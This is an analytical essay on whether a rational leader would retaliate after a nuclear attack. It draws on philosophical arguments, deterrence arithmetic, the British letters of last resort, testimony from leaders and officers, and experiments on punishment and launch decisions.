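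Of these methods, self-corruption is the closest to what the counter-claim calls brainwashing, except that Kavka's agent chooses it for himself. If a state forced an unwilling officer through the same process, it would be brainwashing him in the strict sense.

One objection is that the attempt would probably fail, so bluffing would be a better plan. Kavka replied that a person can bluff while he tries to change, and keep bluffing if he can't. When the possible disaster is large enough, even a small chance of success is worth having. The philosopher Thomas Nagel had argued that no one can justifiably sacrifice his moral integrity, because someone who was justified in doing so would not be sacrificing it. Kavka answered that a person can start the process without doing wrong and still come out of it a worse person.

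The paradox assumes a thoroughly good person, and few presidents or officers will be that good. Kavka recognised this, and added that a person who already intended to retaliate might be wrong to reform himself. Lewis found deliberate self-corruption artificial and thought "a deliberate slacking off in self-improvement" more likely. He believed that some vengefulness is inseparable from loyalty to one's country in people anything like us. He still condemned revenge that would fall mostly on the enemy's own victims. If he was right about loyalty, a state that wants people who would retaliate can probably find them without corrupting anyone.

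### Anger after an attack

Kroon argued that a defender need not change her values. His defender is fully rational and knows that retaliation would be irrational. But when she imagines an attack on her country, she becomes so angry that she imagines choosing revenge. She and her rival both take this as a sign of what she might really do. She therefore keeps her weapons, along with a launch procedure without long reviews or delays that might stop her. She would still prefer to stay rational if an attack came. A rival who attacks is relying on her to do so, which Kroon thought too risky because rationality is fragile.

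Kroon contrasted the angry defender with a woman he called Smith. A certain event would affect Smith's brain and make her psychotic, with disastrous results for whoever caused the event. She declines treatment because her condition deters people from causing the event. She is rational to refuse it, but she can't see what she would do while psychotic as something she intends. The angry defender can see revenge as her own choice, because her anger comes from things she already cares about.

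In Kroon's account, the defender and her rival only predict that her judgement may fail, and they could be wrong. Nobody removes or replaces it in advance. Kroon admitted that people who watch violent films often imagine themselves acting more boldly than they really would, and that his defender can't be certain she would retaliate. He also held that if she stayed truly rational after an attack, she would not retaliate.

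He also considered the objection that this is the same as Kavka's self-corruption. He replied that a corrupted person has acquired aims or beliefs that a rational person could not accept, while his defender's aims have not changed. This reply addresses her character, but for deterrence it matters more that anger makes retaliation only likely. A state that relies on anger has to know whether that likelihood is enough to deter an attack.

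### How likely retaliation has to be

Suppose a rival that attacks gains G if there is no retaliation and loses L if there is. If the chance of retaliation is p, the rival's expected payoff from attacking is (1 − p)G − pL, compared with 0 for not attacking. The rival therefore does better by not attacking when p is greater than G/(G + L).

This threshold was 10% in the earlier example, where the rival stood to gain 10 or lose 90. But losing its main cities might hurt a country far more than anything it could win would help it. If G is 10 and L is 990, the threshold is 1%. A rival who saw a 2% chance that an attack would bring retaliation would have reason enough to hold back.

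The chance of retaliation depends on the whole launch chain. Suppose there is an 80% chance that enough weapons and communications survive, a 50% chance that the president gives the order, and a 90% chance that the crews carry it out. The chance of retaliation is then 36%. Replacing the crews with people who always obey would raise it to 40%. If the president were only 2% likely to give the order, the chance would be about 1.4% with ordinary crews and 1.6% with crews who always obey. In both cases, the chance is above the 1% threshold even with ordinary crews, and replacing them raises it only slightly.

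McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, used the term "existential deterrence" for the idea that large nuclear arsenals deter simply because they exist and nobody can be sure what would happen in a war. Lewis agreed. He thought a country that intended to retaliate only when this would serve some purpose would still pose a terrible threat, because even a strike aimed only at unfired missiles would destroy much else. An enemy also couldn't be sure that the country wouldn't do worse in anger. American planners had drawn up "massive attack options", which would frighten an enemy whether or not anyone meant to use them.

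Lewis supported this with a historical example. In the late 1940s the American arsenal was tiny by 1984 standards, yet Americans thought it was enough to deter Stalin, and Lewis thought they were probably right. The evidence is weak, because Stalin may have had other reasons not to attack. Existential deterrence also needs some real doubt about what the defender would do. If a rival were certain that the president was rational and preferred not to retaliate, p would be 0, and the threat of even a very large loss would not deter an attack.

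A state might try to get around this by committing in advance to retaliate with some probability. Brams and Kilgour discuss a game based on Chicken in *Optimal Deterrence*, and in related work they found that a player whose rival has already struck first can threaten to bring about the worst outcome for both sides with a probability above a threshold. Making the threat leaves the player worse off for a time, but the rival's rational response is to return to mutual deterrence, and neither side then gains by leaving it.

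The threat in their analysis therefore has to be believable, but not certain. A state that had promised a 5% chance of retaliation would prefer 0% once it was attacked, so it would need to fix the chance beforehand, perhaps with a device that drew lots to decide whether to launch the missiles. If a person had to launch them whenever the draw came up "fire", that person would have the same reason to refuse as before. Lowering the probability would make this situation less common, but it wouldn't give the person a reason to fire.

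### Attackers who are harder to deter

A threshold of 1% applies to a cautious attacker who is content with the status quo. An optimistic attacker might believe that a first strike would destroy most of the defender's missiles, and so expect to lose much less from retaliation. A desperate one might expect to lose a great deal by waiting, for example because it is about to lose a conventional war. The table compares the three, measuring gains and losses against what each expects if it does not attack. The numbers are again illustrative.

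| Attacker | Gain if unanswered | Loss if answered | Chance of retaliation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 990 | above 1% |
| Optimistic, expects few missiles in return | 10 | 90 | above 10% |
| Desperate, expects to lose 500 by waiting | 510 | 490 | above 51% |

The counter-claim is strongest when the attacker is desperate. In the launch chain above, the chance of retaliation was 36%, which is too low to deter such an attacker. Crews who always obeyed would raise it only to 40%, while a president who was certain to give the order would raise it to 72% even with ordinary crews. So if the state must remove anyone's judgement to deter this attacker, it should start with the president's. If the attacker is desperate enough, even certain retaliation fails, because an attacker who expects to lose 1,000 by waiting would rather attack and lose 990.

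Another reason threats made on behalf of an ally are weaker is that the defender is less likely to carry them out. Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling* (2017) describes how this problem dominated American writing on deterrence around 1960. NATO could not defend West Berlin with conventional forces, and a nuclear response might have meant national suicide for the United States. Kroon thought his account was less convincing here too, because the anger people imagine feeling on a friend's behalf is a poor guide to what they would do.

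Schelling and others discussed several responses to this problem, none of which required mindless crews. Slantchev describes the American troops in Europe as a trip-wire. They were too few to defeat the Soviet army, but an invasion would have had to overcome them. After losing tens of thousands of its citizens, the United States would have been very likely to fight, even if it had cared little about Europe. The troops made retaliation more likely by giving American leaders a stronger reason to retaliate, without impairing their judgement.

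Schelling's own answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance". A state can let a crisis become so dangerous that accidents, third parties or faults in its own decision-making might start a nuclear war, whatever its leaders want. As Arms Control Wonk quotes him, "the final decision is not altogether under the threatener's control". This makes the outcome depend less on human judgement without changing what anyone would choose. But the defender faces the same risk of war as the attacker, so a state could not safely raise that risk to the 51% needed to deter the desperate attacker.

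### What it costs to remove judgement

If a state launches on warning, an operator who always fires will also fire at false alarms. Suppose that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a real attack and a 1 in 50 chance of an equally convincing false alarm. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of the real risks. Over 1,000 years, there would be about 1 real attack and 20 false alarms, so about 20 in 21 alarms would be false. An operator who always fired would have about a 64% chance of launching by mistake at least once within fifty years.

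This assumes that every convincing alarm leads to an order. Crews who always obeyed would still not launch until the president gave one. The danger is greatest when nobody in the chain of command uses judgement, or when the president decides in a few minutes and everyone below him carries out the order.

Suppose that the people in the chain recognise 90% of false alarms but wrongly dismiss 10% of real attacks. Over 1,000 years there would be 2 mistaken launches instead of 20, and 0.9 launches in response to a real attack, so most launches would still be mistakes. But if the weapons survived and the people who believed the alarm were willing to fire, the chance of retaliation after a real attack would still be 90%, far more than is needed to deter any attacker in the table.

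Certain retaliation might deter more attacks, but with these figures it could prevent at most the one real attack expected in 1,000 years. It would also lead to 18 more mistaken launches in that time, each of which might start the war that the threat was meant to prevent. If a mistaken launch is as bad as an attack, certainty could be worth having only if convincing false alarms happened less than about once every 900 years.

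Better sensors would help, but Slantchev points out that a warning system sensitive enough to detect a scattered attack early will sometimes react to something harmless, such as a satellite falling into the atmosphere. If the response is fully automatic, any such mistake ends in disaster. He describes how American bombers on airborne alert dealt with a similar problem. In a crisis, they would fly to fixed points outside Soviet territory and wait for an explicit order to attack. If no order came, they would turn back, so a breakdown in communications would not start a war.

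If an operator always fired after nuclear explosions had been confirmed, but not before, he would almost never be responding to a false alarm, such as one caused by a faulty satellite. Removing his judgement would therefore be much less dangerous than under launch on warning. He could still fire at the wrong country or in response to an accidental launch, but a state whose submarines had survived could take the time to find out who had launched and whether it was deliberate.

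## What leaders and officers have said and done

Backward induction can't show what a real decision-maker would prefer after an attack. A few people who have been responsible for that decision, or next in line for it, have said what they would have done. Much of the testimony comes from Britain, where every prime minister has to answer the question in writing.

### The letters of last resort

Soon after taking office, a British prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for the commander of each Vanguard-class submarine, which together carry all of Britain's nuclear weapons. The letter tells the commander what to do if a nuclear attack has killed both the prime minister and the person who would decide in the prime minister's place. Il Post's *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026) describes how the chief of the defence staff and other officers bring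 a set of drafts, which the prime minister may use or ignore, and a shredder for whatever is left over. Each letter then goes into a safe inside another safe on board. When a new prime minister takes over, as Andy Burnham did in July 2026, officials destroy the previous prime minister's letters unopened.

Farley (2008), summarising the BBC radio programme *The Human Button*, listed four possible instructions: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or put the boat under American or Australian command. The government has not published the list. Pashby (2026) reports in *Cabinet Office declines to share information it holds about PM's nuke orders* that the Ministry of Defence confirmed in 2015 that the letters exist, and that the Cabinet Office admitted in 2026 that it holds information about the options but refused to release it.

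Naval Gazing's *Letters of Last Resort* (2026) explains that by the early 1970s, a surprise Soviet attack might have destroyed the whole British command system. American forces rely on unlock codes sent from above, but a British submarine can fire without one, so a crew cut off from London could still retaliate. The letters exist to tell its commander whether to do so.

The commander must first establish that Britain has been destroyed, without transmitting anything that might reveal the submarine's position. According to a Cabinet Office brief for the incoming government of June 1983, now in the National Archives, commanders were to begin the procedure if there had plainly been a nuclear attack or if all British naval communications had been silent for four hours. They were first to open a letter from the head of the fleet, which set out when they could open the prime minister's. A later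 test, according to Arms Control Wonk (2007), was whether BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme had been off the air for several days. These delays make a false alarm much less likely than under launch on warning.

The prime minister, however, makes the decision in an office, perhaps years before any attack, and will be dead by the time anyone acts on it. A letter therefore records a plan, which may differ from what the prime minister would do after seeing the country destroyed.

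Nobody else knows what the letter says, so the instruction itself cannot deter anyone. A prime minister who dislikes retaliation can write "do not retaliate" and still benefit from a rival's doubt, as in the successful bluff in the earlier worked example. An updateless prime minister might still write "retaliate", but only if a rival could predict fairly well what prime ministers write.

The radio presenter Ira Glass, quoted in Mental Floss, asked whether publicising a secret letter that might order no retaliation undermines the point of having nuclear weapons. It would if an attacker held back only when certain of retaliation. But the cautious attacker in the earlier example would hold back at any chance above 1%. That attacker would be deterred if one prime minister in ten had ordered retaliation and the submarine could probably carry it out.

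Readers of the blog Naval Gazing disagreed about which instruction makes sense. One thought it stupid to pay for weapons that can survive a first strike and then refuse to use them. Others answered that the submarines had already justified their cost by preventing a war, and that firing afterwards would only make life worse for any survivors. Another pointed out that a few warheads on London and the main bases might kill everyone in authority but leave most of the population alive and open to invasion. Retaliation could then still protect the survivors. The blog's author replied that there would then be plenty of radio traffic, so the commander would look for surviving authorities before turning to the letter.

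They also discussed whether a crew would obey an order not to retaliate, since no government would be left to punish them for firing. One reader argued that the letters can work only if crews obey lawful orders even when they could get away with breaking them. Britain therefore needs a crew that will obey an order to hold fire as reliably as an order to launch. Training that made launching automatic would not produce such a crew, and a commander told to use his own judgement must be able to decide for himself.

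### Callaghan, Healey and later British leaders

James Callaghan, who held office from 1976 to 1979, is the only prime minister who has come close to revealing what he wrote in these letters. According to Farley, he indicated in an old interview replayed on *The Human Button* that he would have retaliated even if Britain had already been destroyed. Callaghan also said that the weapons were valuable only as a deterrent, that he had terrible doubts, and that he could never have forgiven himself if he had survived. He therefore accepted much of the original claim about retaliation but still expected to order it.

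Denis Healey gave the opposite answer in the same programme. He was defence secretary from 1964 to 1970 and one of the people who would have decided whether to retaliate if the prime minister, Harold Wilson, had been killed. Farley reports that Healey had already decided not to order retaliation, even if a Soviet attack destroyed the country, and that he kept this secret during exercises to keep his job. He still authorised the bombers in those exercises.

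Healey may have thought retaliation useless, wrong or both. After he died in 2015, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament praised his courage and called the use of nuclear weapons a war crime. But someone who just saw nothing to gain from retaliating would have made the same choice.

He was also speaking 38 years after leaving the defence ministry, and his views on nuclear weapons may have affected his memory. CND quotes him as saying in 2006 that Britain no longer needed them. A 1986 interview with the American broadcaster WGBH provides some earlier evidence of his doubts. He said that the idea of limiting a nuclear war was "for the birds", and recalled that NATO's European members could not agree on any actual use of nuclear weapons, even nuclear land mines in mountain passes. But he was talking about first use in a European war, and someone could oppose that and still be willing to retaliate.

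Healey helped keep the British deterrent in existence. In an interview with Anderson in *THE LION IN WINTER*, he said that continuing with the Polaris submarines was a mistake in hindsight, but that he would make the same decision again if he knew only what he had known in 1964. Someone can consistently support a deterrent while privately intending not to use it if the aim is to bluff.

More recent leaders have mostly said they were prepared to use nuclear weapons. In July 2016 an opposition MP asked Theresa May in Parliament whether she was personally prepared to authorise a nuclear strike that could kill 100,000 innocent people. She answered "Yes", and added that enemies needed to know Britain would be prepared to use its deterrent. Liz Truss said during her 2022 leadership campaign that she was ready to do it, and Keir Starmer said before the 2024 election that having a deterrent meant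 being prepared to use it. None was asked specifically about the situation in the letters, where the country has already been destroyed.

When someone in or near office publicly says they would retaliate, this is weak evidence that they would, because the statement is itself part of the threat. Leaders have every reason to say it whether or not it is true. Suppose half of all leaders would retaliate and all of them say so, while 90% of the others also say they would. Hearing a leader say it should then raise the estimated chance that they would retaliate from 50% to only about 53%. These figures are invented, but any realistic ones would give a similar result as long as nearly every leader says they would retaliate.

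A "no" is stronger evidence than a "yes", because it weakens the threat and usually does the speaker some harm. Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the opposition, said in September 2015 that he would not use nuclear weapons as prime minister. The head of the armed forces, General Nicholas Houghton, said it would worry him if this view were translated into power. But Corbyn had campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades, so his answer also pleased his supporters. He never became prime minister, so he never wrote the letters.

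People who have left office have less reason to maintain the threat, which makes Callaghan's "yes" more convincing than May's. He may still have wanted to protect his successors' deterrent or his own reputation. The British testimony includes one fairly credible yes and one fairly credible no, which shows that experienced politicians can hold either view but is far too little to estimate how many would retaliate.

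### Leaders in exercises

In 1972, Soviet commanders briefed Leonid Brezhnev and other leaders on what an American first strike would do. General Andrian Danilevich, a senior officer on the General Staff, described the briefing two decades later to the American researcher John Hines in an interview for a Pentagon-sponsored study, *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985*. The commanders estimated that the strike would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and reduce the armed forces to a thousandth of their strength. The leaders were then to take part in launching three missiles with dummy warheads.

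Danilevich said that Brezhnev turned pale and trembled when the time came to press the button. Brezhnev asked the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, several times whether the launch was safe and whether this was really only an exercise.

Brezhnev asked questions to find out whether he was starting a real war by accident, and he pressed the button once Grechko had reassured him. The story therefore doesn't show that he was unwilling to retaliate, though it is sometimes told that way. He was clearly frightened, but a frightened leader might either refuse to retaliate or follow a prepared script because his officers expected him to. The account also depends on one general's memory.

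President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing of France distinguished between starting a nuclear war and answering one. In the second volume of his memoirs, published in 1991, he recalled an exercise that led him to privately resolve never to take a step that would lead to France's annihilation. He added that if an enemy set out to destroy the country, he would immediately make the decision needed to avenge it. Revenge was thus a reason for him to retaliate, as Zagare's theory allows, and his reluctance applied to a decision France could still avoid. He, too, made his refusal public only after leaving office.

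### Officers who doubted an alarm or an order

Several officers are famous for preventing a nuclear launch or helping to prevent one. Each doubted that a war had begun, that an alarm was real or that an order was valid. None had confirmation of a nuclear attack on his country, so they didn't have to decide whether to retaliate, though supporters of the original claim sometimes cite them as rational people who refused at the decisive moment.

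**Vasili Arkhipov, 1962.** During the Cuban missile crisis, American warships were trying to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface near Cuba, and were dropping small explosive charges as signals. The submarine had a nuclear torpedo but no contact with Moscow. It was short of power, and its crew was overheated. In the usual version, given by Sweeney (2022) in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, the captain became convinced that war had broken out and almost launched the torpedo, but Arkhipov, one of the three officers who had to agree, refused. Arkhipov was the chief of staff of the submarine brigade and happened to be on board.

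The evidence for a formal vote is thin. The best-known account, published about forty years later, comes from Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on B-59. Orlov said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, then calmed down after talking to Arkhipov and the political officer, and surfaced. Some officers from the other submarines on the mission doubted that Savitsky had gone so far. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov said the danger came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired near it, which a captain might have mistaken for an attack.

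The rules for using the torpedo are also disputed. Written orders required permission from Moscow, but some of the commanders recalled that an admiral had orally given them more freedom before they sailed. In every account, the charges were not nuclear, so firing the torpedo would have been the first use of a nuclear weapon in the crisis. If Arkhipov did restrain Savitsky, he prevented the start of a nuclear war. His action doesn't show what he would have done if Moscow had been destroyed and he had received an order to fire.

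**William Bassett, 1962.** A post on the forum MetaFilter, *shoot the [lieutenant] if he tries to launch* (2015), summarised a new account in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. On 28 October 1962, American missile crews on Okinawa received what looked like a valid launch order. Bassett, an Air Force captain and the senior officer at the launch sites, noticed two problems. American forces were at DEFCON 2, one step below the alert level for imminent nuclear war, and several of the targets were in countries not involved in the Cuban missile crisis.

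Bassett asked for confirmation and received the same message again. He then told the operations centre either to raise the alert to DEFCON 1 or to order the missiles to stand down, and the officer who had sent the order realised his mistake. Meanwhile, a lieutenant at another site was ready to launch, and Bassett reportedly told airmen to shoot the lieutenant if he tried.

The account comes mainly from John Bordne, who said he served on Bassett's crew. Bassett died in 2011 and could not confirm it. A Japanese journalist reported that a second veteran had supported the story but wanted to stay anonymous. But later in 2015, other veterans of the Okinawa missile force told the military newspaper *Stars and Stripes* that the incident never happened. They argued that it conflicted with the launch procedures they had used and that they would have known about it. Without documents to settle the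 matter, it would be unwise to rely heavily on the story.

Even if every detail of Bordne's account is true, it gives little support to the claim that an operator would refuse to retaliate. Bassett's demand implied that he was prepared to launch if his superiors raised the alert, and the lieutenant was prepared to launch without a raised alert. One of the forum's readers asked what would have happened if the order had been right and Bassett had still held back. By Bordne's account, Bassett was trying to find out whether the order was right, and he accepted a delay to do so.

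**Stanislav Petrov, 1983.** On 26 September 1983, Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the bunker near Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The system reported one American missile, then four more. Sweeney recounts that Petrov thought it made no sense for the United States to start a nuclear war with five missiles. He judged the report false, but could not relax until about 23 minutes later, when the missiles would have landed. An investigation found that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as a launch.

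Petrov's duty was to report an attack. He could not launch anything and had no authority to order a launch. He told the BBC in 2013 that the protocol required him to rely on the computer's readings, although radar operators had told him that they could see no missiles. By his account, he telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. His superiors praised him at first, then questioned him repeatedly and reprimanded him for errors in the logbook.

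Nobody knows how close this came to war. Roggeveen, of Australia's Lowy Institute, points out that Soviet leaders would have had to decide on a counter-strike, and they would presumably have wanted more than one source. But they would have believed that they had only minutes. Petrov's report was therefore one of several points at which someone could have caught the error, and it is impossible to say whether anyone would have caught it at the others.

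Petrov thought any of his fellow officers would have reported an attack. He told the BBC that he was the only one on his team with a civilian education, and that the others were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders. If he was right, military training may have made them worse at detecting a false alarm. But his colleagues never faced that night's readings, so his view is untested.

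**The Norwegian rocket, 1995.** On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a rocket that scientists had launched from Norway to study the northern lights. Its early path looked like that of a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Sweeney notes that Russia went on high alert. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had, for the first time, used his nuclear briefcase, the communications set through which a Russian president can authorise a launch.

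Russian procedure left Yeltsin to decide whether to authorise a strike. He did not authorise one, and within minutes it became clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Specialists disagree about how serious the alarm was. Some regard it as the closest a nuclear state has come to launching by mistake, while others think the system was checking an unusual signal as designed, and that Yeltsin exaggerated. Either way, he was looking at a single rocket and had good reason to wait. His restraint would be evidence of unwillingness to retaliate only if he had believed that Russia was under attack.

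### An adviser who believed the warning

After reading about Bassett and similar cases, another MetaFilter reader concluded that very few people seem willing to launch when they have to do it themselves. The cases are a poor sample for judging this because all the alarms or orders were mistaken, so even a careful person who was willing to retaliate had good reason to hold back. Refusals also make better stories than the many occasions when an officer stood ready to fire and no order came.

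During a false alarm one night, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a phone call reporting that Soviet missiles were on their way, then a second call confirming it and giving a much larger number. According to Reader Supported News' *The President's Weapon*, he decided not to wake his wife because he thought it better for her to die in her sleep. He was about to phone Carter and urge a full-scale response when he learned from a third call that the alarm was false, according to an editor's note to the Bassett article quoted by a MetaFilter reader.

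Most accounts date this to November 1979, when someone accidentally fed a training exercise into the warning computers. But that alarm came in the morning in Washington, so the night-time calls may have come during a computer failure in June 1980. The main source is Brzezinski's recollection, which former CIA director Robert Gates repeated in his memoirs.

If the recollection is accurate, Brzezinski believed that he and his wife were about to die, and he still meant to recommend retaliation. He had time to reflect, at least briefly, and nobody had brainwashed him, so his case is a counterexample to the idea that anyone who believed an attack was under way and could think would hold back. But he was an adviser, and Carter might have rejected his advice. No warhead had landed, so he may have hoped that a quick launch would still serve some purpose. One man's intention also does not show what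 most people would do.

### Harold Hering's question

Harold Hering, a US Air Force major who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training as a Minuteman launch officer in California in late 1973, during President Nixon's Watergate scandal. Although he never received a launch order, Hering asked how he could be sure that the president behind one was sane. The two-key rule guards against a deranged crew member but doesn't check the president's sanity.

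The answers did not satisfy Hering, and the Air Force took him off the course. He asked for other duties, but the Air Force instead moved to discharge him for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. Hering contested this before a board of inquiry, where the Air Force argued that a launch officer did not need to know whether a launch order was lawful. Hering replied that he did need to know, because he was a human being and because an officer's commission obliged him to do what was right for the nation. The board ruled against him in 1975, ending his career of more than twenty years, and he later worked as a truck driver.

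Hering maintained that his question did not amount to a refusal. He had not said that he would disobey a lawful order, and he wanted to know what safeguards existed before he accepted the job. His critics took him to mean that he would turn his key only if someone first satisfied him about the president's state of mind. An officer in an underground capsule could never get that assurance in the few minutes available, or judge anyone's mental health from a coded message, so in practice the condition might have prevented him from launching at all.

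Both sides could appeal to his obligations. An American officer swears to support and defend the Constitution but, unlike enlisted personnel, does not swear to obey the president. Military law still requires officers to obey lawful orders, and a launch force cannot function if each crew first investigates whoever gave the order. What a crew member should do about a possibly unlawful order is a separate moral and legal question.

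Later accounts sometimes make Hering's question broader than it was. The Dish's *The Forbidden Question* (2011) says that he was thrown out for asking whether launching could ever be a lawful order. It also quotes Ron Rosenbaum, the journalist who tracked Hering down, asking whether any order to kill 20 million people could be sane. Someone who answers no to Rosenbaum's question has a reason to refuse every launch, including retaliation. Hering's own question did not rule out a sane launch order. It is most pressing when a president orders an attack without warning, and much less so after a confirmed nuclear strike, when a sane president might order retaliation.

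The Air Force's response is better evidence about the counter-claim than Hering's question is about the original claim. Telling a trainee that he has no need to know whether an order is lawful discourages questions, which fits the loose sense of brainwashing. But nobody used coercion to replace Hering's judgement, and he kept asking. The Air Force removed him from the missile force, which is selection. Healey avoided removal by keeping quiet, so removing people who ask openly does not guarantee that everyone who remains would fire.

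## Experiments and surveys on choosing to retaliate

Few leaders and officers have said what they would do after a nuclear attack, and most of them had reasons not to be fully candid. With experiments and surveys, researchers can present a choice to hundreds of people who have less to hide. But researchers cannot recreate the aftermath of a nuclear attack, so each study uses a milder substitute, and its value depends on what the substitute leaves out.

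### Paying to punish

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, say $10, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal. If he rejects it, neither gets anything. In the one-shot version, two strangers play once, so rejecting a low offer can't get the responder a better one later. A responder who cares only about money should accept $2, just as the defender in the earlier worked example should accept −100 instead of choosing −110.

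Many responders in the ultimatum game reject a low offer, even though both players then get nothing. Werner Güth and colleagues ran the first of these experiments in 1982, and in 2004 Hessel Oosterbeek and colleagues combined the results of 37 papers. Proposers offered 40% of the money on average, and responders rejected 16% of offers. The overall rejection rate was low because most offers were fairly generous. When the offer is less than about a fifth of the money, responders typically reject it about half the time.

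People also pay to punish in larger groups. In an experiment Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002, members of four-person groups decided how much to contribute to a shared project and could then pay to fine one another. Every unit a punisher spent took three from the person fined. No two people met in more than one round, so a punisher gained nothing if the offender behaved better later. Even so, 84% of participants punished someone at least once.

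Backward induction therefore predicts behaviour badly if we assume that people care only about their own payoff. The reasoning is still valid, because a responder who would rather lose $2 than let an unfair stranger keep $8 gets the outcome he prefers by rejecting the offer. Zagare's theory allows for this kind of preference, and the games show that it is common.

People stop acting on this preference when it becomes expensive. Steffen Andersen and colleagues (2011) ran ultimatum games in villages in north-east India, with sums ranging from 20 rupees to 20,000, the largest worth well over half a year's wages. As the stakes rose, rejections of low offers fell almost to zero. This doesn't show that nobody would retaliate after a nuclear attack, because the losses would fall on different people. A villager who rejects 4,000 rupees loses money he could have lived on, but a president whose country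 is already in ruins may have little left to lose, and retaliation would mostly harm foreign civilians.

We can't infer from the games how much that second consideration would matter to him. A responder who rejects a low offer hurts only the person who made it, whereas a nuclear strike kills mostly people who had no part in the decision to attack. Someone willing to deprive a stranger of $8 might refuse to launch one.

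Other experiments suggest when people are less inclined to punish. Sally Blount found in 1995 that people would accept much less money when a random device chose the split than when a person who stood to gain chose it. Whoever decides whether to retaliate might likewise want to less if they thought the attack was accidental. Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel (2011) found that few responders accepted low offers immediately, but a majority did after waiting about ten minutes. An earlier experiment by Ronald Bosman and colleagues found no such effect after an hour's delay, so the evidence on waiting is mixed. If waiting does weaken the desire for revenge, a president who waits until after an attack to decide is less likely to retaliate than one who has to decide while the missiles are in the air.

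### Revenge and self-control

McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017), in *Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It*, applied the psychology of revenge to nuclear deterrence. They argued that people have an evolved desire to hurt those who have hurt them, and that this makes threats of retaliation believable. The desire doesn't depend on calculating what revenge will achieve, so an attacker has reason to expect retaliation even when it would be pointless.

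This would explain why deterrence might work even though backward induction seems to imply that people wouldn't retaliate. But the explanation rests on evolutionary theory and on evidence about much smaller injuries, so it gives no estimate of how many leaders with nuclear weapons would act on the desire for revenge. A rival may not need a precise estimate, since the threshold in the earlier example was a 10% chance of retaliation. The chance would be high enough if leaders took revenge even half as often as responders reject very low offers.

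*The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) looks at leaders in a crisis between two nuclear powers. It starts from a problem in Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance". Later theorists concluded that such a threat works only if leaders lose control of events, since a rational leader who still had a choice would never choose all-out nuclear war.

Pauly and McDermott denied this. An accident such as shooting down an aircraft doesn't start a nuclear war by itself, because someone must still decide how to respond. A rival can't be sure how that person will cope with anger, fear or humiliation, and this uncertainty makes the threat effective. They described three sources of risk: accidents, a leader's weak control over his emotions, and his lack of control over other people. They also thought emotion was more likely to cause sudden escalation than gradual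 escalation. A leader might tolerate several provocations and then respond massively to the next.

They agreed that carrying out a nuclear threat is irrational if the other side will retaliate massively, but like Kroon, they held that a person might do it anyway. They also stressed that people differ greatly in self-control. If so, a rival learns less from knowing that the decider is human than from knowing who the decider is, and laboratory findings about most people may not apply to the person who has the codes.

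### Playing the president

The Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation, is the closest researchers have come to putting people in the position of deciding whether to retaliate. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher on nuclear security, designed it and named it after the nickname for the president's code card. Between September and December 2021, they collected data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (SGS).

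In one simulation, participants wear a headset and play the US president during a missile attack. They have a few minutes to decide whether to launch America's land-based missiles before the attack destroys them. Advisers present three strike options and warn of uncertainty. The simulation ends when a military aide displays the codes for ordering the launch, so participants never see the effects of their decision.

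Most participants launched, but reports differ on the proportion. Riles's interview with Weiner, *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, puts it at two-thirds. In *’15 minutes to save the world’*, a Guardian article that the International Society for Presence Research reposted, Kütt said that only very few had decided not to respond, which suggests fewer than a third. Kütt was describing the results so far, and the two statements may count different groups. Weiner and Kütt (2025) have deposited transcripts of the sessions and follow-up interviews in a data archive under the title *Nuclear Biscuit*, which should allow other researchers to check the proportion.

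On either figure, most people who played the president did not behave as the original claim predicts. But they were deciding whether to launch on warning, so a participant might have launched for a purpose, even a poor one, such as using the missiles before they were lost. Weiner told Riles that people under pressure fell back on learned phrases about protecting military assets and gave less thought to human survival. Someone who held back might only have doubted the alarm. The simulation therefore can't distinguish people who would retaliate without any purpose from people who thought a quick launch would achieve something.

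Weiner and Kütt concluded in their summary for a Princeton SGS seminar that their results call into question whether a president facing an incoming strike would decide rationally. If they are right, the original claim may be true of a rational decision-maker but a poor prediction of what a real person would do.

Weiner then tested whether people chose to launch partly because nobody had mentioned that they could decline. In a survey experiment, some people chose only between strikes with different death tolls, while others also saw an explicit option not to launch. According to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*, more people declined to launch when they saw that option. The increase came from people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, by Slovic, Rodriguez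 Nuesch and Vicente, reports that when the option is missing, most people choose some form of retaliation, even if they are deeply uneasy about it.

Weiner inferred that these people would have preferred not to launch but lacked the presence of mind to say so. Some may instead have assumed that the survey's rules required a strike, whereas a president would know that no rule did. But if her inference is even partly correct, a state that wants its president to retaliate can make this more likely, without coercion or training, by leaving the option not to launch off the briefing card. It would also mean that a "yes" in such an experiment may be very weak evidence of what the person wants.

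### Officials in wargames

Senior officials have usually been more restrained than Weiner and Kütt's participants. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied declassified records of Cold War games in which senior American officials played through crises that might lead to nuclear war. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons because they feared nuclear retaliation, worried about their reputations, and sometimes thought conventional weapons would work better.

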